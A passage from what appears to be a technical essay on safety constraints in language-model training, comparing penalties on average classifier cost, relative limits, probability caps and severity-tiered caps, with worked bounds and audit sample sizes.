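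Pandit and colleagues apply their fixed penalty to the average instead, as λ · max(0, E[Ĉ] − d). Safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, and they say that they enforce safety in expectation, not for each answer. The offsetting is limited because their classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1. With d = 0.05, a perfectly safe answer is only 0.05 below the limit and a certainly unsafe one is 0.95 above it, so it takes 19 perfectly safe answers to offset one that is certainly unsafe.

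Their theorem says that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest absolute reward. A policy that exceeds the limit by v incurs a penalty of λv, so it can be the best choice only if its reward is at least that much higher than the reward of a policy within the limit. But rewards can range from −R to R, so the difference can be as large as 2R, and the bound should be 2ε. Either bound applies to the classifier's average output, and a bound on true harm would have to add the classifier's error. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, also keeps a limit on average learned cost, and uses it to set the weight on cost when a finished model selects among answers.

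### What the weaker limits give up

A relative limit can allow as much harm as the reference policy causes. For example, a model that is no worse on average than Alpaca-7B was before its safety training could still be about as harmful. A relative limit is most useful when people have already accepted the reference policy's level of harm, perhaps because the policy is in use and has a known record. Auditing the reference policy's true mean cost would also let the team turn a fixed limit into a margin, as Huang and colleagues do with scores.

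A cap on the probability of harm, like a classifier trained only on safety labels, treats all unsafe outcomes alike. In the robot tasks, an unsafe run with a cost of 21 would count the same as one with a cost of 1,000.

A cap on the probability of a high cost can still limit the true mean cost if the maximum possible cost is known. Suppose no run can cost more than 1,000 and at most 10% of runs cost more than 20. The mean is then at most 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118. With a cap of 1%, it is at most 29.8. These bounds are loose, but they hold however the cost model spaces its scores, as long as the score used as the threshold corresponds to a true cost of 20.

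A team could also set a separate cap for each level of severity, for example 5% of answers for minor harms, 0.5% for moderate ones and 0.01% for severe ones. The team would have to define the boundaries between the levels, but it would not have to decide explicitly how many minor harms equal a severe one. The strictest cap is the hardest to check. To be 95% confident that severe harms occur in fewer than 0.01% of answers, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 random answers and find none.
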